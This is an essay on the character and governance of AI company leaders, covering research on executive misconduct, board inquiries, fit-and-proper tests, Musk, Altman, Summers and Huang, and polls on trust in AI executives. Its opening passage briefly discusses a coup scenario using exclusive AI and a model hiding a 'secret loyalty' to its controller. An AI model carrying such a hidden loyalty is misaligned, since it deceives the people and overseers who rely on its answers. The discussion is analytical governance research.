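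AI could also make dissent easier. One worried engineer could use it to search all of a company's code, and a part-time director could use it to read thousands of pages of logs before a meeting. This seems likely to help people who already have access, but it won't give them access to files that management has restricted. The director would also need a model that the chief executive doesn't control. A competitor's model would be a better choice than the company's own, because asking a model to check itself for a secret loyalty would prove little.

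Skeptics can also point out that the coup scenario requires one group to have much stronger AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues agree that exclusive access is most dangerous when one project is far ahead. Several companies now have models of similar strength, which is a good reason to doubt that any AI company could soon overpower a large state. That reason is weaker if progress keeps accelerating, because a three-month lead at twice the old pace represents about as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

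A founder who only wants to escape scrutiny from his own staff needs agents that can do the work of the people who would have objected, but he doesn't need a lead over anyone else. According to OpenAI's October figures, its agents still failed, or needed help, on more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

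## How personal conduct is judged, and what research says it predicts

The character of the person giving orders matters more when fewer employees can refuse them. Boards, courts and regulators already have ways to judge whether someone is fit to run a company, and researchers have tested whether executives' private behavior predicts trouble at work. It sometimes does, but the evidence comes from ordinary companies and is a poor basis for predicting how any one person will behave.

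### Six kinds of conduct

Personal conduct matters to a company when it changes the decisions that people there make.

| Conduct | How it could harm decisions | Where the link is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty towards the board or regulators | They approve things they would have stopped if they had known the facts | Boasting about a hobby is poor evidence that someone would hide test results |
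| Lawbreaking | A person who ignores inconvenient laws may ignore safety rules too | The offense is old, minor or unrelated to the job |
| Treatment of staff | Frightened employees stop reporting bad news | Some harsh managers still want to hear about problems |
| Impaired judgment | A leader who is drunk, exhausted or ill makes mistakes in a crisis | The problem doesn't affect working hours, or treatment controls it |
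| Compromising associations | An associate can blackmail or influence the leader | Knowing a criminal is different from taking part in the crimes |
| Offensive speech | Capable people leave, and officials or partners refuse to cooperate | People disagree about what is offensive, and an unpopular opinion may never affect the work |

Dishonesty towards a board or regulator is the most serious of these for an AI company, because most other safeguards depend on accurate information. OpenAI's directors gave a lack of candor as their reason for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023.

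Offensive speech usually has the weakest link to the job. The link is stronger at a company that makes a chatbot, because a leader's opinions can influence the chatbot's answers, as Elon Musk's did with Grok.

One episode can belong in several rows. An affair between two adults may have no effect on a company, but if one is the other's boss and hides it from the company's investigators, it also involves dishonesty and the treatment of staff.

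### Criminal records, luxury goods and fraud

*Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2014) used background checks to study chief executives and finance chiefs. Some of their companies had published fraudulent accounts, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and others had made serious but unintentional errors. The researchers looked at the executives’ legal trouble outside work, from traffic violations to drug charges and domestic violence, and at their ownership of expensive cars, boats and houses.

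Executives with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud themselves. Their records did not predict fraud by colleagues or honest mistakes in the accounts. Chief executives who owned luxury goods were no more likely to commit fraud, but other insiders at their companies were, and the accounts contained more errors. The gap between their companies and those of more frugal chief executives widened the longer they stayed in charge. Davidson and colleagues think a legal record reflects a person's disregard for rules, while luxury goods go with a lax culture that spreads through the company. They found some evidence that free-spending chief executives hired free-spending finance chiefs, and that boards supervised these chief executives less closely over time.

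Even if a trait is more common in one group than another, it can be a poor basis for choosing one person. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 chief executives commit fraud, and that 20% of them have a legal record, compared with 5% of the honest executives. A board that rejected everyone with a record would turn away 49 of the 980 honest executives and only four of the 20 fraudsters. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the outcome being predicted is rare.

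The study also includes only frauds that the SEC caught and pursued, and its samples were small because background checks are expensive. Reckless companies may hire reckless people, which would explain part of the link. For luxury goods such as boats, the cause could run the other way, because inflated profits raise the bonuses that executives use to buy them. Davidson and colleagues got similar results when they used several methods to account for selection. In an overview of this research, Dey (2022) reports that even minor traffic tickets are associated with more fraud and insider trading, and recommends that boards pay attention to executives' behavior off the job.

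### Scandals and share prices

Cline, Walkling and Yore asked in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions* whether a personal scandal costs shareholders money. They collected accusations of dishonesty, substance abuse, sexual misconduct and violence that had nothing to do with the company's business. Their data covered 219 separate indiscretions and 106 related observations from 1978 to 2012. Most concerned sex, usually affairs, according to WFSU, a public broadcaster.

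The researchers compared how each company's shares moved when the news came out with how they would normally have moved. If a company's shares usually rise 1% when the market does, but fall 3.1% on a day when the market rises 1%, the news seems to have reduced their value by 4.1%. Walkling (2017) reports in a summary with the same title that the average loss was 4.1%, or $226 million, when the chief executive was accused, and 1.6%, or $110 million, across all the managers in the sample.

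Investors could have been reacting to the cost of lawsuits and severance pay, or to doubts about the person's integrity. The researchers attribute much of the effect to damaged reputations. After a chief executive's scandal, companies won fewer major new customers and joint venture partners, and their profit margins fell. They were also more likely to manipulate their earnings and to face unrelated fraud charges or shareholder lawsuits.

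Weak boards could explain part of the link between private misconduct and misconduct at work in the last finding. Cline and colleagues found that indiscretions were more common at poorly governed companies, where boards were less likely to dismiss anyone. A weak board might miss false accounts as well. Reporters may also look harder at the private lives of executives whose companies are already in trouble, in which case the scandal would be partly a result of the company's decline.

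The probability that a chief executive left rose by 41% after an indiscretion. If that is a relative increase, a 10% chance of leaving in a given year would become 14%. Those who stayed lost an average of about $400,000 in salary and bonus. Most executives kept their jobs, and Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018) infer in *The Market Price of Managerial Indiscretions* that boards thought these executives were worth more than the damage they had done. Given the finding about poor governance, some of those boards may have been unwilling to confront them.

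### Narcissism and bigger bets

Psychologists use "narcissism" for an inflated sense of one's own importance combined with a need for admiration. Few chief executives will take a personality test for a researcher, so Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for signs of narcissism in public records. In *It's all about me* (2007), they scored 111 chief executives who ran computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They measured how prominent each executive was in press releases and how prominent the executive's photograph was in the annual report. They also counted words such as "I" and "me" in interviews and compared the executive's pay with that of the company's second-highest earner.

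Companies whose leaders scored higher changed strategy more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results swung between big wins and big losses, but on average they did no better or worse than other companies.

That average would reassure an investor who owns shares in many companies, because gains at some offset losses at others, but it is less reassuring for people who share only in the losses. Suppose a cautious leader always makes the company $10 billion, while a bold one has an even chance of making it $60 billion or losing it $40 billion. Both average $10 billion. If the bold leader's failures also do $30 billion of damage to the public, the public loses an average of $15 billion under that leader, and shareholders bear none of that loss unless the company has to pay for the damage.

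Later research has made it less clear what these scores measure. A leader's photograph may be large because the communications department likes it, and high pay may follow from good results. Of 43 studies that used such measures, 37 either failed the usual standards of reliability or reported no evidence of reliability. Honsová et al. combined 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended heavily on the method of measuring narcissism. When chief executives rated themselves, narcissism had a weak or negative link to company performance. When other people rated them, the link was slightly positive. Measures taken from documents, such as the size of a signature, gave inconsistent results.

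Daniela Pauknerová, one of the three researchers, suggests in *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company* (Prague University of Economics and Business) that it makes more sense to ask when such a leader helps or harms. Confidence and speed are useful in an emergency, but they can turn into excessive risk-taking, and some of these leaders ignore feedback. Research summarized by the Strategic Management Society (2024) found that chief executives with high narcissism scores steered directors towards a more optimistic discussion of risky proposals, and the directors then gave those proposals more money. Over time, these chief executives filled their boards with sympathetic directors. The study also used photographs and relative pay, so its measure has the same weakness, but a board can watch for this behavior without deciding whether anyone is a narcissist.

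### How far these results apply to AI leaders

Six companies are too few for any statistical test, and their leaders differ from the executives in these studies. Owning luxury goods doesn't distinguish one billionaire from another, and a $400,000 pay cut would matter little to any of these leaders. The average company in the scandal study seems to have been worth about $6 billion, judging by the losses in dollars and percent, while SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion at its offering price. If a scandal cost SpaceX the same 4.1%, its shareholders would lose more than $70 billion, but investors who bought the shares in June already knew a great deal about Musk.

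The studies measured false financial accounts, share prices and acquisitions. None tested whether a leader's private conduct predicts the release of a dangerous model, and too few such releases have happened for anyone to test this.

Some of the mechanisms probably apply to AI companies better than the numbers do. People who deal with a leader they don't trust will want more evidence before they agree to anything, whether the company sells software or AI. A weak board can let both personal misconduct and false reporting continue. The scandal study found more misconduct where dismissal was unlikely. That is relevant to companies whose founders nobody can dismiss, although founder control and a lazy board make dismissal unlikely for different reasons.

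### Board investigations and the McDonald's ruling

A board that receives a serious complaint about a chief executive usually appoints directors who aren't involved to oversee an inquiry. They hire a law firm, which secures the executive's messages before anyone can delete them, interviews witnesses and puts the allegations to the executive. The directors then decide whether to take no action, impose conditions or dismiss the executive, and how much to publish.

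A hurried inquiry can miss a lot, as McDonald's found after its board dismissed the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee. The board dismissed him "without cause", so he kept a large severance package. After a tip the next year, the company searched his work email and found evidence of relationships with other employees that he hadn't disclosed. It sued him, and in 2021 he returned cash and stock worth about $105 million and apologized.

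McDonald's shareholders also sued the directors and David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, on the company's behalf. They alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself. In January 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery established in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. Officers must try in good faith to collect the information they need in their own area, and must deal with warning signs or report them to someone more senior. They can't ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law just because it concerns another department. Judge Travis Laster also held that harassing employees could itself breach an officer's duty of loyalty to the company.

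Under this rule, a head of safety at an AI company who saw colleagues falsifying a model's test results would have to act or tell the board. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, so their duty covers all of it. But plaintiffs have to prove bad faith rather than just carelessness, for example by showing that the officer knew of the warning signs and deliberately did nothing.

The judge dismissed the shareholders' case five weeks later. He found that the directors had known of the harassment problem by the end of 2018 but had then responded with new policies, training, outside consultants and a hotline. Directors only have to try in good faith. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) quotes the judge as writing that "Fiduciaries cannot guarantee success".

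The claims against Fairhurst, which the judge had allowed to proceed in January, also failed. The decision to sue an officer belongs to the board, and shareholders can sue in its place only if they show that the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. The shareholders had argued that the directors feared liability themselves, but that argument no longer held once the judge dismissed the claims against the directors. The main legal risk for an officer who neglects the duty is therefore a suit by the board itself. No court decided whether the allegations against Fairhurst were true. The law firm notes that the dismissal raises doubts about how much weight the January ruling will have in later cases.

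### Bars and security clearances

The SEC issued its own order over McDonald's in January 2023, as Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* (2023) notes. The SEC charged Easterbrook with misleading investors about why he had left. He agreed to pay $400,000 and to stay out of the management of listed companies for five years, without admitting or denying the charge.

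Judges deciding whether to bar someone from serving as an officer or director of a public company consider how serious the securities violation was, whether it was intentional, what the person gained, and how likely it is to happen again. In September 2018 the SEC sought to bar Musk after he wrote on Twitter that he had secured funding to take Tesla private. He settled two days later without admitting or denying the charge. He paid $20 million and gave up Tesla's chairmanship for three years, but remained chief executive. In 2023 a jury in an investors' lawsuit found him not liable for the same posts.

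A bar would not stop anyone from running OpenAI or another private company. It also would not take away a founder's shares, so a barred founder with most of the votes could still choose the directors.

Governments use security clearances to decide whom to trust with secrets. American officials consider 13 subjects, including foreign ties, debts, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and honesty during the vetting. They weigh how serious and recent the conduct was, whether the person has changed and whether someone could use it for blackmail. They refuse clearance if doubt remains. This rule makes sense for access to secrets, which nobody has a right to, but it would be harsh as a test for running a company.

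An executive who is refused a security clearance doesn't lose the job, but the company can lose business. A company cleared for classified work needs a senior manager cleared to the same level. It can sometimes put the work in a subsidiary run by someone else and exclude the parent company's leaders from it.

### A fit-and-proper test, step by step

Banking regulators go further and approve senior managers before they start. In a fit-and-proper test, the regulator checks a person's honesty, competence and finances. Britain's version is a useful model because its criteria are detailed and public. Suppose a country applied it to chief executives of AI companies, and that Karin, an invented candidate, used to run a medical software business.

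The AI company would first ask for references from everyone who employed her in the past six years, check for criminal convictions and write down what she would be responsible for, such as risk assessments and release decisions. If the company thought she was suitable, it would apply to the regulator.

The regulator would find two problems under honesty, integrity and reputation. Eleven years ago, a court fined Karin for drunk driving, and two years ago, a medical regulator found that she had withheld an unfavorable test report. Under the British criteria, the regulator would consider how serious and relevant each matter is, how long ago it happened, how Karin explains it and what she has done since. It would give little weight to the driving offense but a lot to the withheld report, because that matter is recent and an AI regulator would also depend on her for test results. If she failed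 to mention either matter in her application, the omission could count against her more than the matter itself.

Competence and capability would have to be judged somewhat differently at an AI company. A bank's chief executive has to understand credit and capital. Karin would need to understand what safety tests can miss and when to believe staff who say a model isn't ready, though she wouldn't need to know how to train one herself. Her experience with medical software might help.

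A banking regulator judges financial soundness by looking for unpaid debts and bankruptcy. At an AI company, it would be more useful to ask whether Karin had borrowed so much against her shares that a delayed release could ruin her, or whether she owned part of a major supplier.

The regulator could then approve her, approve her with conditions, or refuse. As a condition, it might require the head of safety to send test results directly to the regulator for Karin's first two years. She could challenge a refusal before an independent tribunal. Once she had the job, the company would have to review her fitness every year and report serious new facts.

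The case of Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, shows how much candor matters in the test. In 2023 the British regulator fined him and banned him from senior roles in finance because he had approved a letter from Barclays that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. It acted over the letter rather than the friendship alone. Staley denied acting without integrity and appealed. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine.

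### Larry Summers and the director nobody can remove

Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, left OpenAI's board over his association with Epstein without any regulator's involvement. Two years after he joined the board, a congressional committee released emails between the two men. On November 17, 2025, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed", took responsibility for continuing to communicate with Epstein and announced that he would step back from public commitments. Metz (2025) reports in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that Summers resigned from the board two days later.

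Hutchinson (2025) reports in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations* that no survivor has accused Summers of wrongdoing and no public evidence suggests he was involved in Epstein's crimes. The plausible harm to OpenAI came from doubts about his judgment and the board's credibility. He was one of two directors who had overseen the review of Altman's dismissal, a task that requires outsiders' trust. No public evidence suggests that his correspondence with Epstein affected that review.

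OpenAI said only that Summers had decided to resign and that it respected his decision. The case shows that public exposure can end a directorship quickly, but OpenAI published no finding about his fitness, so it is unclear what standard the board would have applied if he had stayed. The American Economic Association later went further, banning him for life in December. Fortune (2026) reported that Harvard was still reviewing his ties to Epstein in February 2026, when he was to resign from the university as well.

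Summers had one seat on OpenAI's board and no block of votes, and the company could continue without him. Musk, by contrast, is SpaceX's controlling shareholder. Fortune (2026) reports that large investors complained before the company's listing that, "as a mathematical matter", he can lose his posts only if he votes against himself. If SpaceX's directors ever concluded that he was unfit, they could investigate, publish their findings or resign in protest, but he would still choose their successors.

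Banking law tests owners as well as managers. In Britain, anyone who wants to own 10% or more of a bank needs approval first, and regulators can suspend the voting rights of a person who buys such a stake without it. American banking regulators also examine the integrity and finances of people who seek control of a bank. If a test for AI leaders covered only the chief executive, a founder could avoid it by giving up the title and running the company through someone else.

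### The case against testing AI leaders

As of early December 2026, the three main proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, concentrate on models and on what companies must do to make them safe. None appears to include a test of leaders' suitability.

Legislators have good reason to hesitate, because a government that can declare a person unfit can use that power against critics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. It cited his character and communist associations, but he had also made powerful enemies by opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The US energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, because the process had been unfair. In April 2025 President Trump ordered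 agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims of a stolen election. The order also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at a private company. An AI chief executive who opposed an administration's policies could expect similar treatment if the law let the government judge executives' fitness.

Words such as "integrity" and "reputation" are vague enough that officials acting in good faith could disagree about whether an insulting post or an unpopular friend makes someone unfit. An official with a political motive could also use either one as a pretext. Leaders who can't tell in advance what will count against them may avoid saying anything controversial, including that a government's AI plans are dangerous.

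A test could also protect the people it was meant to check, because those who already run AI companies would find it easiest to prove their competence and would probably advise the government on the standard. Mark Zuckerberg started Facebook at 19, and Liang Wenfeng came to AI from a hedge fund. A rule requiring experience managing large AI systems might have excluded both, though it would approve them now. A regulator would also find it much harder to reject the founder of a company the government relies on than to reject a newcomer.

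These tests also sometimes miss the weakness that matters. British regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little banking experience, as chairman of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital.

Legislators could avoid some of these problems with a narrower rule that ignored leaders' private lives and opinions but allowed a court to remove a leader who had knowingly misled a safety regulator. The standard would be clearer, the government would have to prove its case to a judge, and newcomers would face no entry test. But a court could act only after the deception, when the model might already be on sale. At a founder-controlled company, the order would work only if it also suspended the leader's voting rights.

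California already has part of such a rule. SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The company pays the fine, and the law doesn't require the person who made the statement to leave.

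## Whether leaders' conduct changes public trust in AI companies

No American regulator vets the people who run AI companies, so customers, investors and employees judge them for themselves. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, distinguishes trust in someone from trustworthiness, which is whether that person deserves it. She thinks increasing trust is a poor goal in itself, because people who trust a swindler would be better off trusting less. To place trust well, people need evidence that someone is competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. For example, a parent may trust a teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school bus.

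Leaders can gain public trust by being likeable, even if they are no more trustworthy. Most people can follow an interview more easily than a model's safety tests. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched one of two interviews with the same instructor, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version liked his accent and appearance better, though these were the same in both. Viewers who like an AI executive could similarly judge that person to be more honest.

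### What people think of the leaders

In a November 2026 survey, 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group it asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*, Pew Research Center).

Polls about named leaders are harder to compare. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and its companion, *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), report answers to the question "How favorable or unfavorable is your opinion of each of the following technology executives?" In its *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), Napolitan News Service asked whether people had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of Elon Musk and didn't offer a neutral answer. The figures for Mark Zuckerberg, from a Pew Research Center survey, are almost two years old.

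| Leader | Date and sample | Favorable | Unfavorable | Don't know of him | Neutral or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | April 2026, 2,000 adults | 18% | 28% | 31% | 24% |
| Dario Amodei | April 2026, 2,000 adults | 12% | 13% | 50% | 24% |
| Elon Musk | June 2026, 1,000 registered voters | 42% | 48% | 2% | 9% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | February 2025, adults | About 25% | About 67% | 6% | Few |

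About three-quarters of Americans therefore had no opinion of Amodei, and more than half had no opinion of Altman. Yet when CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed people aged 18 to 34 in August, more than three in four said they didn't trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026). The figures were lower for Zuckerberg (71%), Musk (70%) and Altman (69%), according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026).

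The survey question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", and the only answers offered were apparently "trust" and "don't trust". Someone who has never heard of Amodei could reasonably choose "don't trust", so his result probably reflects obscurity as well as suspicion. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies in a May poll that Axios (2026) published with Harris, so a company can evidently have a good reputation even when half the country doesn't know who runs it.

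### Results by party

Opinion of Musk depends heavily on party. In early 2025 about three-quarters of Republicans liked him, and more than eight in ten Democrats didn't. The April and June 2026 figures in the table were published without a party breakdown, so they don't show whether the same is true of Altman or Amodei.

Companies' reputations have become more partisan too. Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Morning Consult (2025) found that 43% of Democrats trusted Silicon Valley, down from 51% in 2023, while Republicans' trust had risen 12 points since 2021 to 39%. Morning Consult linked the change to tech leaders' courtship of President Trump. The Harris Poll (2026) placed more emphasis on AI itself and worries about jobs, the environment and concentrated wealth.

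The change of president, rather than the conduct of chief executives, may explain some of the shift. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that the parties had also switched positions on whether the government can regulate AI effectively. People often trust institutions more when their own party is in power.

### What Musk's politics cost Tesla

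The best causal evidence comes from car sales. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (2025), Gillingham, Kotchen and two colleagues at Yale used monthly registrations of new vehicles to compare how Tesla's sales changed in American counties with different shares of Democratic and Republican voters. This comparison removes the effect of problems that affected every county equally, such as Tesla's aging models.

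Suppose Tesla sells 100 cars a month in a Democratic county and 50 in a Republican one, and later sells 90 and 75. Sales in the Republican county grew by half. The same growth would have brought the Democratic county to 150, so its 90 sales are 60 fewer than expected. The study applies this reasoning to counties with many different mixes of Democratic and Republican voters.

"The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales" estimates that without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold 67% to 83% more vehicles between October 2022 and April 2025, or 1 million to 1.26 million more. The estimated effect grew over time. In the first quarter of 2025, after Musk had helped elect Trump and joined his administration, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher without those activities. The paper also estimates that his activities raised other companies' electric and hybrid sales by 17% to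 22% as buyers switched.

Industry analysts doubted that Musk's politics had reduced Tesla's sales by as much as the Yale study estimated, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). The estimates imply that Tesla sold about 1.5 million vehicles in those 31 months and would otherwise have sold at least 2.5 million, or about a million a year. Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold around 671,000. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced the extra cars.

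The method also assumes that sales in both kinds of county would have followed similar trends without Musk's politics. This may be wrong, because Democratic areas adopted electric cars earlier, and drivers there may have been ready sooner to try a competitor's model. Tesla very probably lost many sales because of Musk's politics, but the number is much less certain.

National polls would have been a poor guide to this loss. Musk's favorable rating among registered voters fell only from 46% in November 2024 to 42% in June 2026, according to Napolitan News Service. A stable average can hide Democrats turning against him while Republicans warm to him, and Tesla had relied on Democratic buyers. The study also measures a reaction to politics rather than a loss of trust in O'Neill's sense, since a Democrat can refuse to buy a Tesla and still believe that its brakes work.

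### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

A boycott campaign called QuitGPT began in early 2026, partly over a donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump super PAC. It grew at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon just after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that on February 28, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Anthropic's app, Claude, reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

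The spike in deletions was real but is weak evidence of lasting losses. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even a fourfold increase can involve few users. OpenAI had recently reported 900 million weekly users, and the campaign claimed about 1.5 million participants. If all of them had been weekly users and left for good, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.2% of its weekly users.

It is also hard to tell what people were protesting. The campaign drew on anger at both Brockman's donation and the company's government work. The largest spike followed a contract, so some people who deleted the app that weekend may never have heard of Brockman.

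A survey experiment can separate such causes by giving randomly chosen people different information. Aaron Chatterji, later OpenAI's chief economist, and Michael Toffel used this method with Apple in *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (2019). Some respondents read that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, opposed an Indiana law that critics said would permit discrimination against gay people. Those respondents were more willing to buy Apple products, especially if they supported same-sex marriage. But the study measured stated intentions rather than purchases, and Cook's statement concerned a political issue, not his honesty. A similar experiment on Altman could show half the respondents a fair summary of the trial testimony about his candor, along with his reply, and then ask everyone whether they would give ChatGPT their medical records.

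### What carries over to business customers

An effect as large as the one in the Tesla study seems unlikely for AI that businesses buy. Neighbors can see a Tesla and may judge its owner by it, but outsiders mostly can't see what software a business uses. Purchasing departments compare software on price, performance and security, and changing suppliers may mean rewriting systems and retraining staff. A company may still switch if its own customers or employees object.

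A leader's decisions can also lose a company business more directly. Trump's order came after Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

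Anthropic's refusal may lead some people to trust it more and a cautious government contractor to avoid it. A leader's honesty should matter more than his charm to most business buyers, since they depend on the supplier's promises about how it will handle their data.

### Anger at products

Much of the public's anger is about what AI companies make and build. Wilkins reports that in the CNBC survey, 60% of young adults wanted data center construction to slow down and 45% expected AI to hurt their careers, a worry that would remain if a kinder person ran OpenAI. Before Anthropic's listing, Gizmodo relayed a report that the company's prospectus would present public hostility to its products and data centers as a key risk. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had negative opinions of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling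 firms were far more unpopular.

The largest state investigation of OpenAI is also about its products, not Altman's character. Attorneys general from 42 states are taking part (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York's subpoena of June 12 asked for documents on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously. The questions about Altman's outside investments came from a smaller group of attorneys general.

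### Investors and Jensen Huang's eleven days away

A company has key-person risk if one person's departure or disgrace would badly hurt it. Nolan lists Amodei's reputation among the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX told investors that Musk's actions and statements could help or harm it even when they were unrelated to the company. Investors bought both offerings in record amounts, but we can't tell from this what they thought of either man, because they were also investing in SpaceX's rockets and satellites and in Anthropic's Claude.

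OpenAI has delayed its stock market listing, so there is no public share price yet to show how investors reacted to the testimony about Altman. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer, told Reuters that every institutional investor reading the transcript was "doing their own credibility analysis on Altman".

Nvidia provides much clearer evidence that investors care who is in charge. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports that he had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. Being a target is not an accusation of wrongdoing. The shares fell as much as 14% that day but closed only 4.3% lower, according to Talk Fuse's *Nvidia shares recover from 14% fall after Jensen Huang quits* (2026). The board ruled out his return on November 17, then voted unanimously six days later to reinstate him, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026).

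Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day Huang returned, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026). Some of the gain reflected relief about the whole industry, since Micron's shares rose about 19% and Intel's 16%. AI shares had also fallen sharply the week before. Even so, the rise is hard to explain unless investors thought Huang was worth hundreds of billions of dollars to the company.

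Investors reached that view before the investigation was over, when they had Nvidia's assurances but no published findings. Nvidia said that its directors were satisfied with Huang's candor and, after hearing from senior American officials, were confident that he posed no national security risk. It also said that a committee of independent directors would finish its inquiry, which Huang supports. A reaction on this scale also makes a board less independent in practice, because directors now know roughly how much dismissing him again could cost shareholders.

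### Researchers who left

Employees see more of a leader than the public does, so their departures can be better evidence, but they leave for different reasons. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The State of AI reports that he had joined for the company's safety reputation and described its safety work as sincere, though hard to protect when competitors are moving. He was objecting to the race between AI companies rather than to Amodei's conduct.

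Some employees who left OpenAI in 2024 criticized its leaders. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, said he had disagreed with them about priorities for some time and that the company had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had lost trust in their ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

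Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement is strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he was prepared to lose his equity over it. It doesn't prove that he was right about the company's leaders. OpenAI later released former staff from these agreements and let them keep their shares. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to take back equity and was embarrassed by it.

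### Personalities and structure

Some critics think attention to leaders' personalities distracts from rules and incentives. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an accusation that Anthropic quietly weakened its safety policy over time. Anthropic has presented the revisions as improvements. Anyone can compare the versions without judging Amodei, and a likeable successor would inherit the same policy. Sharma similarly advises investors to test whether the people who can pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target.

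This criticism is persuasive where other people can overrule the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that one chief executive gives a dangerous order 1% of the time and another 5% of the time. If colleagues and directors stop nine in ten of those orders, the rates of dangerous orders carried out differ by 0.4 percentage points, but if nobody can stop them, the rates differ by 4 points. This is why a leader's character matters so much at a company like SpaceX.

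So character is part of the structure, but popularity is still a bad measure of it. O'Neill suggests looking for people who make themselves vulnerable to those they ask to trust them, as a shop does when it accepts returns without asking why. AI leaders could do this by giving outside evaluators access that is hard to take away, or by accepting a board that can overrule them.

Nvidia's directors vouched for Huang personally. They had also recently formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance and national security, and they began looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. These changes could help catch a problem even if the directors have misjudged Huang.
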